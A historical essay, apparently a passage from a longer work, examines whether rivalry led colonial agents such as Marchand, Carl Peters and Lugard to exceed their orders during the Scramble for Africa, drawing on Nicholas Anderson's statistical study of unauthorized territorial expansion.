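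Five days after the battle a Mahdist steamer came into Khartoum, its crew unaware that the city had fallen. Its hull was full of nickel-plated bullets of European make. Kitchener sent the newspaper correspondents back to Egypt and started upriver with five steamers, two Sudanese battalions, some artillery and a company of British infantry. On the 18th he sent a note ahead to prevent an accidental clash. The reply came down the river the next morning in a small steel rowing boat with a Senegalese sergeant and two men, according to Winston Churchill's account of the campaign, excerpted by History Moments (2022). In his letter Marchand congratulated Kitchener on his victory and welcomed him to Fashoda. He also stated that he had occupied the country "by order of my Government", as The Spectator reported when the letter came out in London.

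The two men talked in private for about 45 minutes on Kitchener's steamer. Kitchener said that the French were trespassing on Egyptian territory and asked them to leave. Marchand said he could not leave without orders from Paris. The Spectator gathered from the published despatches that he was ready to die at his post, so an attempt to pull down his flag would probably have started a fight. Kitchener left it up and proposed to raise a flag of his own nearby, and Marchand agreed.

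The flag was Egypt's. Cartwright puts this down to tact, but it was also a strong legal move. In 1894 France had forced Britain and Leopold to give up an agreement over the same region by insisting that Egypt's rights there were still valid, so it could hardly object to the Egyptian flag four years later. Marchand could also accept the flag without conceding anything to Britain.

Grenier says both officers had orders to leave questions of sovereignty to their governments. That fits Kitchener's orders, but Delcassé did not send Marchand such an order until September, too late for it to cross Africa before the meeting. Marchand had only the general instruction of 1896 to avoid fighting, and he seems to have decided for himself to talk and wait.

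Kitchener then made the French position very uncomfortable. He left an Egyptian battalion and two gunboats at Fashoda under a British officer, Lieutenant Colonel Jackson. He also declared martial law along the river and banned the transport of war material on it. Marchand complied, but he could not warn the crew of the *Faidherbe*, which was away upstream, so he arranged for the British not to fire on it. Churchill wrote in *Life at Fashoda* that the two garrisons lived in "polite antagonism".

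Kitchener also controlled the news. The British army's telegraph ran to Khartoum, and steamers carried messages from there to Fashoda. Marchand's messages had to go by river and runner back to the Ubangi, and in September and October floating vegetation blocked that route. So Delcassé had to ask Salisbury to pass on a message to Marchand. Salisbury agreed, but made it clear that the favour did not change Britain's position.

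Europe therefore first heard about Marchand's situation from Kitchener. According to a cable report of October 1898, kept by the National Library of New Zealand, Kitchener said the French would have been annihilated if the Mahdists had been defeated a fortnight later. Marchand's telegrams partly support this claim, since he had expected the Mahdists to besiege him in late September unless the British took Omdurman first. But by then he had received fresh supplies, including enough ammunition to bring his stock to 90,000 cartridges, and he was never short of food. The French government could not check any of this until Marchand's reports arrived.

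The calm at Fashoda depended on who was in command. Marchand went to Cairo in October to report, leaving Captain Germain in charge. Germain began patrolling aggressively and occupied the right bank of the Nile. Jackson's protests had turned into threats by the time Marchand came back and apologized. Germain's conduct is the one clear case at Fashoda of a man on the spot making matters worse on his own initiative.

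### London and Paris

On 9 September Salisbury told the French government that all the Mahdists' territory now belonged to Britain and Egypt by right of conquest. He was willing to discuss other boundaries, but not this claim. Delcassé first tried to make the mission look less official, telling Sir Edmund Monson, the British ambassador, that Marchand had no mission to Fashoda and was only an "emissary of civilisation", according to the same cable news. Two weeks later the British government published Marchand's letter, which mentioned orders from the French government.

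By then Salisbury had published the diplomatic correspondence, which was unusual while a dispute was still going on. The Spectator wrote on 15 October that the government had "nailed its colours to the mast". Simner thinks Salisbury wanted to frighten the French into retreat and that the move worked too well. Politicians of all parties backed him, some newspapers called for war, and he found it hard to hold them back. Every minister in London and Paris now had to consider how a concession would look.

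Both navies began to prepare for war, though it is not certain which moved first. Cartwright says that the French mobilized their fleet at Toulon and the British strengthened their Mediterranean fleet in response. Grenier says that both fleets went on a war footing in mid-October, while Simner dates the British war orders to the last week of the month. French agents were reporting British fleet movements, and on 1 November Courcel warned that Britain would strike within hours if it decided that war was inevitable. When a French diplomat in London urged France to make its own military preparations, Delcassé wrote on his despatch that he wondered what that could mean against the world's leading naval power.

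Sources also disagree about how far Britain threatened France. Cartwright says the British government told the French to leave or face a war, and Simner says Monson gave Delcassé much the same message. Grenier, who cites the diplomatic documents, says Britain never formally demanded that Marchand withdraw, and even stated in writing that it had not, but refused to negotiate while he was at Fashoda. Courcel used this distinction to argue that since Britain would not bargain, France was free to choose its own reasons for leaving.

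Neither government wanted to fight. Salisbury persuaded his cabinet not to send an ultimatum. Kitchener told the German consul-general in Cairo that he did not expect a war, and newspapers in both countries grew milder in the second half of October, apparently because ministers had asked them to. Delcassé had little choice, because the French admirals did not think they could win and Russia, France's only ally, was unenthusiastic. The Dreyfus affair, in which forged evidence was used to convict an army captain of spying, had also thrown the army and the country into crisis.

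On 3 November Delcassé instructed his representative in London to tell Salisbury that the mission would leave Fashoda because of its "precarious situation" and the unhealthy conditions there. Marchand, who was in Cairo, took the order badly and complained that the government was making him a scapegoat for its own retreat. Delcassé replied that a soldier is judged by how well he carries out his orders, whatever he thinks of them. Delcassé was also furious that Marchand had left his post. He apparently didn't know that the colonial ministry had given Marchand permission. Marchand went back to Fashoda, and on 11 December he led his men east into Ethiopia.

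France and Britain settled the border in a declaration of March 1899. The border followed the watershed between the Congo and the Nile, a line that Kitchener had also suggested. France gave up the Nile basin, and Britain accepted French control of Wadai, Kanem and Baguirmi, farther west. The French negotiators removed a phrase that put the land east of the Nile in the British sphere, because someone might have read it as covering Egypt. The declaration was an addition to the June 1898 agreement that had ended the two countries' contest on the Niger.

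### Orders, restraint and responsibility

Fashoda is poor evidence that agents go further than their principals want when a rival is near. One French minister had told Marchand to go there, and another had told him to raise the flag. Kitchener followed precise orders and used his discretion to avoid a fight. Ministers in London and Paris did most of the escalating, by publishing despatches and readying fleets. Marchand's anger in Cairo shows that he was more attached to Fashoda than his government was, but he still obeyed.

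But the quarrel existed only because Marchand was there, as a result of decisions earlier ministers had made two or more years before. Delcassé recognized in September 1898 that the plan no longer suited the situation, but by then he could neither reach Marchand in time nor recall him without public humiliation. He had helped create the problem by being the first to promote a Nile expedition, in 1893, and later by leaving Trouillot's letter unanswered for two months. Field doubts that a prompt answer would have helped, since it could not have reached Marchand before October and the British would have objected just as much to the island.

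It is harder to say whether the race made anyone act more violently. The French and British did not fire on each other, but the race may have brought forward the battle of Omdurman, where thousands of Mahdists were killed or wounded. In February 1898 Courcel reported that Britain was hurrying its Sudan campaign to forestall Marchand. But he was interpreting a hint from Salisbury, and Britain had other reasons to advance. Grenier holds that the main reason was always to recover the Sudan for Egypt.

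Historians disagree about how to divide the responsibility within Paris. Roger Brown, in *Fashoda Reconsidered*, stresses domestic politics. According to Grenier, Brown argues that Hanotaux had lost influence by opposing the prosecution of Dreyfus in 1894, which allowed Delcassé to get the Nile policy through the cabinet. Marc Michel, in *La Mission Marchand*, suggests that Hanotaux was coming around to expansion anyway through his contacts with colonial enthusiasts, including his relative Charles Mangin, an officer on Marchand's expedition.

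Grenier accuses Archinard, Marchand and Mangin of something close to conspiracy, because they used a colonial lobby group, the Committee for French Africa, to change government policy. Field instead sees a consistent policy of pressing Britain for concessions, which one minister after another approved. But Field relied on the published diplomatic documents, whereas Archinard's advice to feign compliance was in the colonial ministry's files. Both accounts can be largely right, because successive ministers wanted a French presence on the Nile, while officials in one ministry quietly removed the conditions that another had attached to it. If anyone overreached, it was Archinard, who was working in Paris.

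Félix Faure, the French president, said afterwards that "we have behaved like madmen in Africa" and blamed "irresponsible people called colonists". Berthelot, Guieysse, Bourgeois and Lebon had all approved or extended the mission during his presidency.

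## Uganda and Borgu, 1889 to 1898

Carl Peters went to Uganda without orders from Berlin, unlike Marchand, who had orders from Paris. Otto von Bismarck, the German chancellor, had spent months trying to stop Peters. Five years later the British officer Frederick Lugard, who had a formal letter of appointment from the company that employed him, raced a Frenchman to Nikki, in West Africa. Peters had behaved in much the same way when nobody was competing with him. This weakens what would otherwise seem the best example in the Scramble of a rival's presence making an agent exceed his orders.

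### The treaties of 1884

Peters, a 28-year-old historian and philosopher, led the founding of the Society for German Colonization in 1884. The society meant to take colonies itself rather than only campaign for them, as others did. By September it had collected money from about 350 members, the German Foreign Office had turned down several of Peters's schemes, and the leaders feared a revolt if nothing happened soon. According to Anderson in *Inadvertent Expansion*, Peters wrote to the Foreign Office on 20 September to announce an expedition to the mainland opposite Zanzibar, and left without waiting for an answer. The Foreign Office's reply, a cable that Bismarck had personally approved, reached Zanzibar before he did. It said that he was there at his own risk and could not count on protection for any territory he claimed.

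Peters went ahead, and in a little over a month he signed at least ten treaties and claimed some 140,000 square kilometres. At each stop he asked a chief for permission to camp, spread rumours about his great power and handed out rum and presents. Then he got a signature and raised the German flag. One of his three companions died, and he abandoned another who was seriously ill. On 17 December he reached a French mission on the coast, starving.

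Anderson mentions no rival expedition on this journey. The pressure to hurry came from the society's own members.

The word "agent" also fits Peters only loosely. He held no government commission, and his only principal was a society he led. He bet that Berlin would adopt his claims afterwards, and later wrote that he had knowingly accepted the risk of refusal.

The gamble succeeded. Bismarck received a full report on 15 February 1885 and decided nine days later to make the territory a German protectorate, although he had said in 1881 that he would pursue no colonial policy as long as he was chancellor. Peters had already done the work, and he promised that the society would run the colony at little expense. Colonies were also popular, and Bismarck's allies had just done well in an election after campaigning for them. Above all, Britain was unlikely to resist. It needed German diplomatic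 support for its occupation of Egypt, and it was dealing with a war in the Sudan and a crisis with Russia. It had also told Bismarck that its interests lay mainly on the island of Zanzibar. When the sultan of Zanzibar protested, Bismarck sent five warships into his harbour.

Anderson uses the term "inadvertent expansion" for this pattern, in which agents take territory without authorization and their government then accepts it. Bismarck's government let Peters run the company that governed the new colony.

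### The expedition Bismarck tried to stop

Peters and his subordinates tortured and murdered people around the company's stations and held women as sexual slaves. The company nearly went bankrupt and recalled him at the end of 1887.

He found a way back through Emin Pasha, a German-born doctor who governed the far south of the Sudan for Egypt. The Mahdists had cut Emin off from the north, and a British expedition under Stanley had set out to rescue him in January 1887. The following year, a German committee centred on Peters announced that it would do the same. In private, Peters called his expedition "a large-scale colonial, political enterprise", meant to bring Uganda, the southern Sudan and the Nile basin into the German empire.

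Bismarck sent mixed signals at first. In August 1888 he wished the committee success, since the young emperor Wilhelm II and prominent members of every major party supported it. In September, people on the coast of German East Africa rebelled against the company's taxes and harsh rule. Bismarck blamed Peters and turned against the expedition. He argued against it in a long memorandum to the emperor, planted hostile stories in the newspapers and lobbied the committee's supporters one by one. In December he promised Lord Salisbury that Peters would get no official support. The following June the German ambassador assured Salisbury that Uganda lay outside the sphere of German colonization.

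When Peters reached Zanzibar on 31 March 1889, the German and British navies were blockading the coast to put down the rebellion. A few days earlier Bismarck had told Salisbury that the blockade should apply to all armed vessels, and the British navy seized Peters's guns. The sultan forbade 600 porters to join him. Peters telegraphed his committee three times for help before it replied that the Foreign Office "refuses all mediation and support".

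Peters answered that if the government did not want the expedition, it should have forbidden it from the start. He had a point. Peters was popular, and Bismarck had obstructed him by every quiet means he had, so Peters could say that no one had ordered him to stop. In June he slipped past the blockade with a little over 100 people, instead of the 700 he had planned, and landed on the coast of what is now Kenya. No telegraph reached that coast until 1890. Peters wrote that once inland, the expedition would be "masters of the situation".

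In late July Peters set off up the Tana river. When porters began to desert, he had some flogged and others shot, and put the rest in chains. His men plundered and burned villages, took thousands of cattle and fought anyone who stood in their way. Rivalry isn't needed to explain this violence, since Peters was also cruel as an administrator, when he was competing with no one, and the worst of the march came before he met any trace of a British expedition on the lake.

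Bismarck's attempt to stop Peters may have made the violence worse, because it left Peters with no goods to pay for passage through other people's land but enough rifles to take what he needed. He would probably have been brutal even with full stores, but an agent who is obstructed and keeps going has fewer peaceful ways to proceed.

### Jackson's letters

Peters's competitor was Frederick Jackson of the chartered Imperial British East Africa Company. He had left Machakos, in Kenya, on 5 August 1889 with 535 men. *Messrs. Jackson and Gedge's Journey to Uganda via Masailand* (Ravenstein, 1891) describes Jackson's task as exploring a new road to Lake Victoria and looking out for Stanley.

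Jackson's expedition was far larger and better supplied than Peters's, but it also used violence. After the murder of a third porter in January 1890, Jackson sent out a party that killed two local people and brought back 32 women and children. He released them five days later in exchange for ten small elephant tusks.

In November Jackson had reached Mumias, a town north-east of the lake, and found letters from Mwanga, the kabaka (king) of Buganda, the strongest kingdom in what is now Uganda. Mwanga was fighting a civil war against a Muslim party that had put his brother on the throne, and he wanted Jackson to come at once. Jackson put it off, for reasons that Ravenstein says "need not be entered into here", and in December went north to explore and shoot elephants.

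Peters arrived while Jackson was away. *New Light on Dark Africa*, Peters's own account of the expedition, confirms about half of the usual story, in which he read Jackson's letters, saw his chance and rushed to Buganda first. Peters read the letters and printed some of them, but he denied opening any. He wrote that Ali Somal, the headman in charge of Jackson's camp, showed him the letters, hoping to frighten him out of going further west, and let him copy them.

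In one of the letters, dated 1 December 1889, a French missionary offered on Mwanga's behalf to accept the company's flag and give the company a monopoly of trade and about 3,500 pounds of ivory in return for help. In another, addressed to Emin Pasha, a British missionary named Mackay urged him to use his troops to restore Mwanga as an agent of the British company. From these letters, Peters learned what the British wanted in Uganda, what Mwanga was offering and that Jackson had not gone there.

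It is less clear that the letters made Peters hurry. Ali Somal had asked him to wait two weeks for Jackson, and Peters had refused before he saw any of them. After reading them, he asked for guides to Unyoro, a kingdom further west where he still hoped to find Emin, by a road that avoided Buganda. He turned towards Buganda later, when he learned on the road that Stanley had already taken Emin away. Peters had good reason to tell the story this way, because it made him look like a rescuer rather than a man who used someone else's letters to race for a treaty. He had also admitted in private that the rescue was a pretext. But the order of events is plausible, and it suggests that the letters gave him an opportunity more than a reason to hurry.

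The rivalry also led to an attack on the neighbours of a town near Mumias. The town's ruler, Sakwa, wanted help against these neighbours, whom Peters calls the Mangati. By Peters's account, Sakwa had repeatedly offered to accept the British flag if Jackson's party would attack them, and the British had refused. Sakwa then made Peters the same offer. Peters had scruples about attacking, under the German flag, people who had done him no harm, so he lent Sakwa 35 men but sent no flag or Europeans with them. The men burned two villages and killed 56 people. On 1 February 1890 Sakwa signed a treaty that made Peters his lord. Sakwa had got the attack he wanted by playing the Europeans off against each other, which Msiri had tried and failed to do in Katanga.

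Mwanga had regained his capital by the time Peters reached it. He did not want German protection, but on 28 February he signed a treaty of friendship. Jackson, who had not been racing Peters, got back to Mumias on 4 March and learned that Peters had passed through a month before.

### Why Germany gave Uganda up

When reports of the treaty with Mwanga reached Europe in late May, German ministers became even keener to settle with Britain. The new foreign minister had already promised that Germany would treat anything Peters did as "null and void". Under the treaty of 1 July 1890, usually called the Heligoland-Zanzibar Treaty, Germany recognized that Uganda lay in the British sphere and accepted a British protectorate over Zanzibar. It also gave up Witu, its small protectorate on the Kenyan coast. In return it received Heligoland, a group of North Sea islands of less than two square kilometres,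 and minor concessions in West Africa. Peters came out of the interior at Bagamoyo on 16 July and was too angry to speak when he heard about the treaty.

Peters had presented the German government with the same kind of fait accompli in 1884. Anderson argues that Germany responded differently in 1890 because the danger was greater. By then Britain had decided to stay in Egypt, so it depended less on German support there, and it regarded the whole Nile valley as vital to Egypt's safety. Germany was on bad terms with both France and Russia and needed British friendship. Bismarck had even offered Salisbury an alliance in January 1889. The best evidence for Anderson's argument is that Wilhelm II made the decision Bismarck would have made, even though he wanted more colonies than Bismarck did and had liked the expedition. Wilhelm had dismissed Bismarck in March 1890, while Peters was still inland.

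Two other things had changed besides the danger. In 1886 Germany had agreed that Kenya lay in the British sphere, and in 1887 the two countries had promised to discourage annexations behind each other's territory, so most of Peters's new treaties broke an agreement. The German government had also learned how expensive his colonies were. He had promised in 1885 that the society would run East Africa cheaply, but the government had since had to rescue the company and pay for a war. These two episodes cannot show which reason mattered most, but Anderson's larger count of territorial acquisitions tests more broadly how much danger mattered.

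Although Berlin disowned Peters's treaties, the new chancellor promised him a reward if he behaved, and a few weeks later Wilhelm gave him the Order of the Crown, third class. Within about a year Peters was back in East Africa as an imperial commissioner, where his brutality soon helped start another uprising. An ambitious officer watching this would have learned that Berlin might disown his treaties but probably wouldn't end his career.

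British pressure on Buganda increased after the race with Germany was over. Mwanga refused an agreement that Jackson brought him in the spring of 1890. The British company's next envoy, Lugard, arrived at the end of the year with an armed force and chose a site for a fort without asking, according to the Daily Monitor's *Lugard arrives armed and unannounced*. About a week later, almost six months after Germany had given up its claim, he put a treaty in front of Mwanga, who signed because he feared war if he refused.

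### The race to Nikki

Lugard's next race was for Borgu, a country west of the middle Niger that Nigeria and Benin now share. The Royal Niger Company had signed more than 300 treaties by 1894 and claimed over 300,000 square miles for Britain, according to *Europe and Africa*, a diplomatic history. An Anglo-French agreement of 1890 had drawn a line from Say, on the Niger, to Lake Chad, but left the land between the company's territory and the French colony of Dahomey undivided. The French wanted that land to connect Dahomey with their possessions further up the Niger. Nikki was believed to be the capital of Borgu, so a treaty with its king looked like a claim to the whole country.

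*Europe and Africa* says that the company sent for Lugard when it heard that Captain Decoeur of the French colonial army was approaching. But Lugard's letter of appointment, listed in the Bodleian Libraries' *1894-1895 and 1897-1898 Expeditions to West Africa (continued), 1894-1896*, is dated 24 July 1894, and Decoeur left Marseille only four days before Lugard left Liverpool, according to the literary site Brittle Paper (2013). Decoeur can't have been near Nikki when the company hired Lugard. The company was probably reacting to Decoeur's earlier journeys in the region, or to news of his plans.

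Lugard clearly had the authority to sign a treaty at Nikki. The company had hired him to get it, and the British government had chartered the company to make such treaties. He reached Nikki by forced marches in November 1894, signed a treaty and left. Decoeur arrived days later and signed one of his own. The rivalry plainly made Lugard hurry, but it did not make him exceed his orders, because the company wanted him to hurry.

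Arriving first settled very little. In May 1895 Lugard, back in London, told an interviewer that the governor of Dahomey had led an expedition up the Niger. According to *The Niger Territory*, a press cable from that month, The Times thought that only good relations between London and Paris kept the company's troops from expelling the French. If that is right, the troops on the river were more ready to fight than the two governments were.

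### Posts face to face

Early in 1897 the company's army was fighting Nupe and Ilorin, two states east and south of Borgu. In those same weeks a French expedition came north from Dahomey and set up four stations on the way. It reached the Niger at Ilo on 25 January and moved down the river in February to occupy Bussa. The company's leaders hurried north after their war, but the French officers they found "refused to withdraw without orders from Paris", according to *French Colonial Expansion*, a chapter of the same diplomatic history. Marchand gave Kitchener the same answer at Fashoda the next year.

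The French also went back to Nikki, this time in force. *Footrace to Capture Borgu*, a newspaper telegram from Lagos dated 8 December and probably from 1897, reports that they fought five engagements with the local people before they held the town, and that the king fled into the bush. The French then argued that Lugard's treaty was void because France had effectively occupied the place. The rivalry thus gave them a reason to conquer Nikki quickly and visibly, since occupying it was their best argument against the treaty. They were already conquering the country behind Dahomey and might well have taken Nikki later even if the British had no treaty there. But this is the clearest sign in either race that competition between Europeans led to the use of force against Africans.

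On the British side, much of the pressure came from Joseph Chamberlain, who had become colonial secretary in 1895. He had the government raise its own West African Frontier Force in 1897 and put Lugard in command. Chamberlain wanted the force to set up posts among the French ones by occupying villages the French had not occupied. The troops were to stand their ground without starting a fight. By the spring of 1898, British and French flags were flying within a short walk of each other in parts of Borgu. Lugard had doubts about the plan, which made peace depend on the tempers of junior officers. Salisbury was much readier than Chamberlain to give up territory for a settlement.

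The officers had motives of their own. Hannah (1969), in *The Origins of Indirect Rule in Northern Nigeria, 1890-1904*, writes that local officials tended to overrate the importance of small clashes. He adds that French soldiers and sailors could win medals and promotion in the colonies, and perhaps restore some of the honour their army had lost to Prussia in 1871. These motives may explain why French officers pressed forward, but they do not show that the officers disobeyed orders. At Bussa, the officers deferred to Paris on the one question that could have started a war. Among the British, at least, the colonial secretary was more willing to risk a clash than the officer he put in charge.

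The telegraph helped. *French Colonial Expansion* says that the wires between Europe and Africa were busy for days and praises the officers on both sides for keeping their troops under control. Unlike Peters or Marchand, the officers in Borgu could receive orders from their capitals to stay put, and they obeyed. Their obedience also prolonged the standoff, which lasted about sixteen months, because no officer could back away from an opposing post on his own authority.

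Britain and France signed a convention on 14 June 1898, three months before Kitchener met Marchand. Between the 15th and the 17th, both sides simultaneously withdrew their troops from the places they were giving up on the middle Niger, so neither had to leave first. France kept Nikki, although Lugard had signed his treaty there before Decoeur. Britain got Bussa, although French troops had occupied it for more than a year. The garrison at Nikki outweighed the earlier treaty, but the one at Bussa was only something France could trade. This fits Swanepoel's doubts about effective occupation.

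The border split Borgu in two. Adéwálé Májà-Pearce, a writer who retraced Lugard's route in 2015 with a delegation from the emir of Borgu, says the Nigerian part is now divided among four states, with the Bariba a minority in each. He recalls in *Being Lord Lugard* that the ruler's spokesman at Nikki kept the visitors waiting for more than an hour, and that his own companions later blamed the wait on Anglo-French rivalry.

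### Waima

British and French soldiers did kill each other in West Africa in these years, but by mistake. In December 1893 both countries had sent columns against the Sofas, the warriors of the ruler Samori Touré, near the border between Sierra Leone and French Guinea. On the 23rd a French party under Lieutenant Maritz attacked a British camp at Waima. Three British officers, seven of their men and ten people on the French side died. The British carried the wounded Maritz into their camp. Before he died, he explained that he had mistaken the British for Sofas led by Arabs.

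Britain and France had claimed neighbouring land around Waima without marking the boundary, and each was fighting the same enemy there without telling the other where its troops were. More than a year after the clash, Sir Edward Grey told the House of Commons that no one had ever traced the boundary, according to Hansard. The rivalry was only a background cause, since nobody was racing for Waima and no one had ordered an attack on the British. A precaution like the note Kitchener sent ahead to Marchand in 1898, to prevent an accidental clash, might have saved the men killed at Waima.

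The incident did not set off a series of reprisals, partly because both governments could see that the attack was an error. *The Catastrophe in Africa*, a press cable of January 1894, describes the French newspapers as calm and says the French cabinet had reportedly decided to make amends if the British account proved true.

Compensation took more than eight years. By 1899 the British government could say that Waima lay about twelve miles on its side of the border, but it still had to convince the French, and then the two sides had to agree on arbitration. Their agreement, published by the FCDO (1901), the British foreign ministry, also covered a French claim for the loss of a steamer, the *Sergent Malamine*. It set compensation for the steamer at between £5,000 and £8,000 and let the arbitrator decide the amount for the dead. In July 1902 he awarded Britain £9,000, according to Press' *Britain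 and France* (1902).

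## What a count of 251 territorial acquisitions says about rivalry

Historians remember Katanga, Fashoda, Uganda and Borgu partly because rivals met there or nearly did, so these cases may not be typical. For *Inadvertent Expansion*, Nicholas Anderson tried to list every occasion between 1816 and 2014 when a great power took foreign territory by force or pressure. He found 258, and could determine whether the capital had ordered the expansion in 251 of them. Of those, 55, or 22 percent, were inadvertent, meaning unauthorized but later accepted. Anderson calls the other 196 intentional.

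Anderson found that inadvertent gains were less common where another great power's interests were involved. This counts against the idea that rivalry pushes agents to exceed their orders, but less than it first appears to, because his list contains only territory that somebody succeeded in taking and a capital chose to keep.

### How Anderson coded a case

Anderson counted only coercive acquisitions, which excludes purchases such as Alaska. The land had to be foreign and either inhabited or claimed. The state had to intend to stay, and the attempt had to succeed. The list covers nine great powers and includes each acquisition once, whatever its size, so Tahiti in 1842 counts as much as Manchuria in 1932.

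He then coded an acquisition as intentional if the head of government or the foreign, defence or colonial minister had approved it in advance. To code one as inadvertent, he wanted one primary source or two secondary sources indicating that none of them had approved it, and he met that standard in all but three cases. Britain had 20 of the inadvertent cases, France 19, Russia seven, Germany and Japan four each, and the United States one.

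Anderson often had trouble finding out who had decided to take a territory. Historians tend to explain why it was taken and how it was governed, and they write that "Russia" took it without saying who in Russia decided. Governments also had reason to hide that they had lost control of their officers. Anderson therefore thinks inadvertent expansion was probably more common than he could establish.

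His coding depends only on what leaders in the capital had approved. A man who did exactly what his chartered company told him to do would still count as unauthorized if no minister had agreed. The coding also ignores how an agent behaved while taking the territory, so an officer who burned villages during a conquest he was ordered to make does not count as overreaching. The closest measure of violence is whether the power took the land mainly by armed force or by diplomacy. Diplomacy accounts for 45 percent of the inadvertent cases and 40 percent of the intentional ones, a difference too small to mean much.

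### What the telegraph changed

Anderson recorded whether each territory had a station on the global telegraph network when the power acquired it, as a rough measure of the capital's control over its agents. He reports ten inadvertent cases with a station and 75 intentional cases without one, and the rest of the table follows by subtraction.

| Territory when acquired | Inadvertent | Intentional | Total | Share inadvertent |
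|---|---|---|---|---|
| Telegraph station | 10 | 121 | 131 | 8% |
| No telegraph station | 45 | 75 | 120 | 38% |

The gap is 30 percentage points. Some of it could come from differences in date and distance, since telegraph lines spread over the century and reached nearby places first. The median inadvertent case dates from 1874 and the median intentional one from 1896, and the inadvertent cases were on average about 1,500 kilometres further from the capital. Anderson therefore used a regression to compare cases while holding constant the year, the distance, whether there was a wider war, whether the power used force or diplomacy, and the power's institutions, type of government and relative strength.

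In this model, an acquisition with a telegraph station was about 23 percentage points less likely to be inadvertent than a similar one without (coefficient −0.234, standard error 0.074). The plausible range is roughly 9 to 38 points, so the effect is probably real, but its size is quite uncertain.

A telegraph did not guarantee obedience. Manchuria had a telegraph station, but Japanese officers conquered it without orders because the army there was largely independent of the government in Tokyo. Most acquisitions of territory without a station were still intentional, since a government could give orders before an expedition left.

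### Fewer unauthorized gains where the risk was higher

Anderson also coded whether each acquisition was risky. He counted it as risky if it met any of five conditions:

- The land belonged to another great power.
- It bordered another great power's national territory.
- It belonged to an ally of another great power.
- Taking it broke an agreement with another great power about that territory.
- It belonged to a regional power, such as the Ottoman Empire, Egypt or China before 1949.

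About 10 of the 112 risky acquisitions (9 percent) were inadvertent, compared with about 45 of the other 139 (32 percent). Anderson mentions eleven risky inadvertent cases in his text but names ten in his notes, and only ten fits the 9 percent. With the same controls as before, a risky acquisition was about 14 percentage points less likely to be inadvertent than a similar safe one (coefficient −0.140), with a plausible range of about 3 to 25 points.

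Six of the ten exceptions are German colonies that Britain, France and Japan took during the First World War, when they were already at war with Germany. Three of those six are Pacific island groups that Japan took in a single month. The other four exceptions are Florida in 1818, two Russian gains at China's expense in the 1850s, and Manchuria. It was therefore very rare for an agent to take land in peacetime at the risk of a clash with another major power and for his capital to keep it.

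### Why capitals gave territory back

Anderson argues in *Inadvertent Expansion* that an unauthorized gain appears on his list only if an agent takes the territory and the agent's capital accepts it. He thinks weak control mainly affects whether agents try, and the risk of a clash mainly affects whether capitals accept.

Governments did run great risks for territory they had decided to take, but according to Anderson, they could prepare for those risks. Leaders who plan a conquest can choose the place and time and get ready for the reaction. When an officer surprises them with a conquest, they have chosen neither and may have to face another power unprepared.

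France's two chances at Tonkin, in northern Vietnam, illustrate this. François Garnier claimed the region without authorization in 1873. He was killed, and Paris gave the region back because it worried about how Germany and Britain would react. Henri Rivière did much the same in 1882, and this time Paris kept it because it expected little trouble, but a war with China followed. In both cases, ministers acted on the risk they saw at the time. Russia's governor in Central Asia, Konstantin von Kaufman, took the Ili region from China without authorization in 1871. St Petersburg held it for almost ten years, then returned it for fear of war, although opinion in the capital favoured keeping it. Berlin followed the same pattern when it accepted Peters's treaties in 1885 and rejected his later ones in 1890.

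Anderson chose these cases to make good comparisons, so they show that home governments sometimes rejected gains out of fear, but not how often. He also describes governments rejecting gains for other reasons. In 1835 the British colonial secretary gave up the Transkei, in southern Africa, because it seemed worthless and the treatment of its people revolted the public. In 1881 the French government disliked the terms of a treaty that Joseph Galliéni had made in West Africa, so it refused the treaty.

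### Why the list cannot show what rivals did to agents

If Anderson is right about acceptance, rivalry could make agents much more reckless and still be compatible with his risk result. Suppose that officers on a quiet frontier seize territory without permission ten times, and their home government keeps eight of the gains. On a contested frontier they do it twenty times, but the government is frightened and keeps only four. Rivalry has doubled the number of unauthorized seizures, yet a list of completed gains would show half as many on the contested frontier. These numbers are invented, but the data don't rule them out.

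It is also possible that agents were more careful near a rival because they expected their capital to disown them, which would produce the same low share of inadvertent gains. Telling these possibilities apart would require data on attempts that failed or that capitals rejected. Anderson left those out because they are so hard to find. When a minister quietly told an officer to withdraw, the episode often went unrecorded. Anderson suspects that unauthorized attempts failed and were rejected more often than ordered ones, so the missing cases are probably not a random sample.

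The 9 and 32 percent are also hard to interpret because they are shares of all acquisitions. A share can fall because governments ordered more conquests, even if their agents disobeyed just as often. Rivalry plausibly led governments to order more, as it did when French ministers sent Marchand to the Nile. In Anderson's data, intentional expansion rose during the Scramble and again in both world wars.

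The list of inadvertent gains omits most of the races described so far. Leopold's Congo Free State was not a great power, so Katanga does not qualify. Marchand's occupation of Fashoda is not on it because France withdrew. The list includes Peters's treaties of 1884, from a journey on which he had no known competitor, but not those of 1889 and 1890, when he was racing a rival.

### Risk is not the same as a race

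Even with a complete list, we would need a better measure of rivalry. Anderson designed his risk variable to capture the danger of a serious reaction, and it does not record whether a rival expedition was on its way. Two powers could race for land that neither held, that was far from both their national borders and that no agreement covered, and the race would meet none of his five conditions.

This seems to have happened repeatedly in Africa. Twelve of the inadvertent gains on Anderson's list took place south of the Sahara between 1880 and 1900, and he counts none of them as risky. One is Rhodesia in September 1890, where Rhodes's company was competing with Portugal for Mashonaland and the country around it. Anderson does not count Portugal as a great power, so this rivalry did not make the acquisition risky in his coding. Another is the Congo in September 1880, presumably Brazza's treaty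 with the Makoko, made while Stanley was working for Leopold on the same river. So some unauthorized agents who had competitors are in the low-risk group, where inadvertent gains were more common.

The result for risk also depends on sub-Saharan Africa, the region that matters most for the colonial races. When Anderson repeated his regression with a control for each region in turn, most of the results held, but risk lost its statistical significance when he controlled for sub-Saharan Africa, which supplied 24 of the 55 inadvertent cases. The apparent effect of risk may therefore be partly a difference between Africa and other places. In Africa, agents often took land without permission, and the land rarely belonged to a great power or its ally. Fear of a clash may still have mattered there, as Berlin's treatment of Peters suggests, but the statistics can't separate the effect of risk from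 whatever else was different about Africa.

The telegraph result survived all of these checks. It is better evidence that supervision restrained agents than the risk result is that rivalry did.

### What would test the claim

According to the Dickey Center at Dartmouth College, Dan Altman has collected 175 conquest attempts, including failures, between 1918 and 2024, a period that begins too late to cover the Scramble. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites a finding by Altman and Melissa Lee that in about one in five attempts since 1950, the military may have acted without orders from civilian leaders. In *Why Territorial Disputes Escalate*, Altman and Lee (2022) argue that many seizures since 1945 stem from officers' career incentives, and that the point is often to be seen taking territory. An officer with that motive might overreach even without a foreign competitor nearby.

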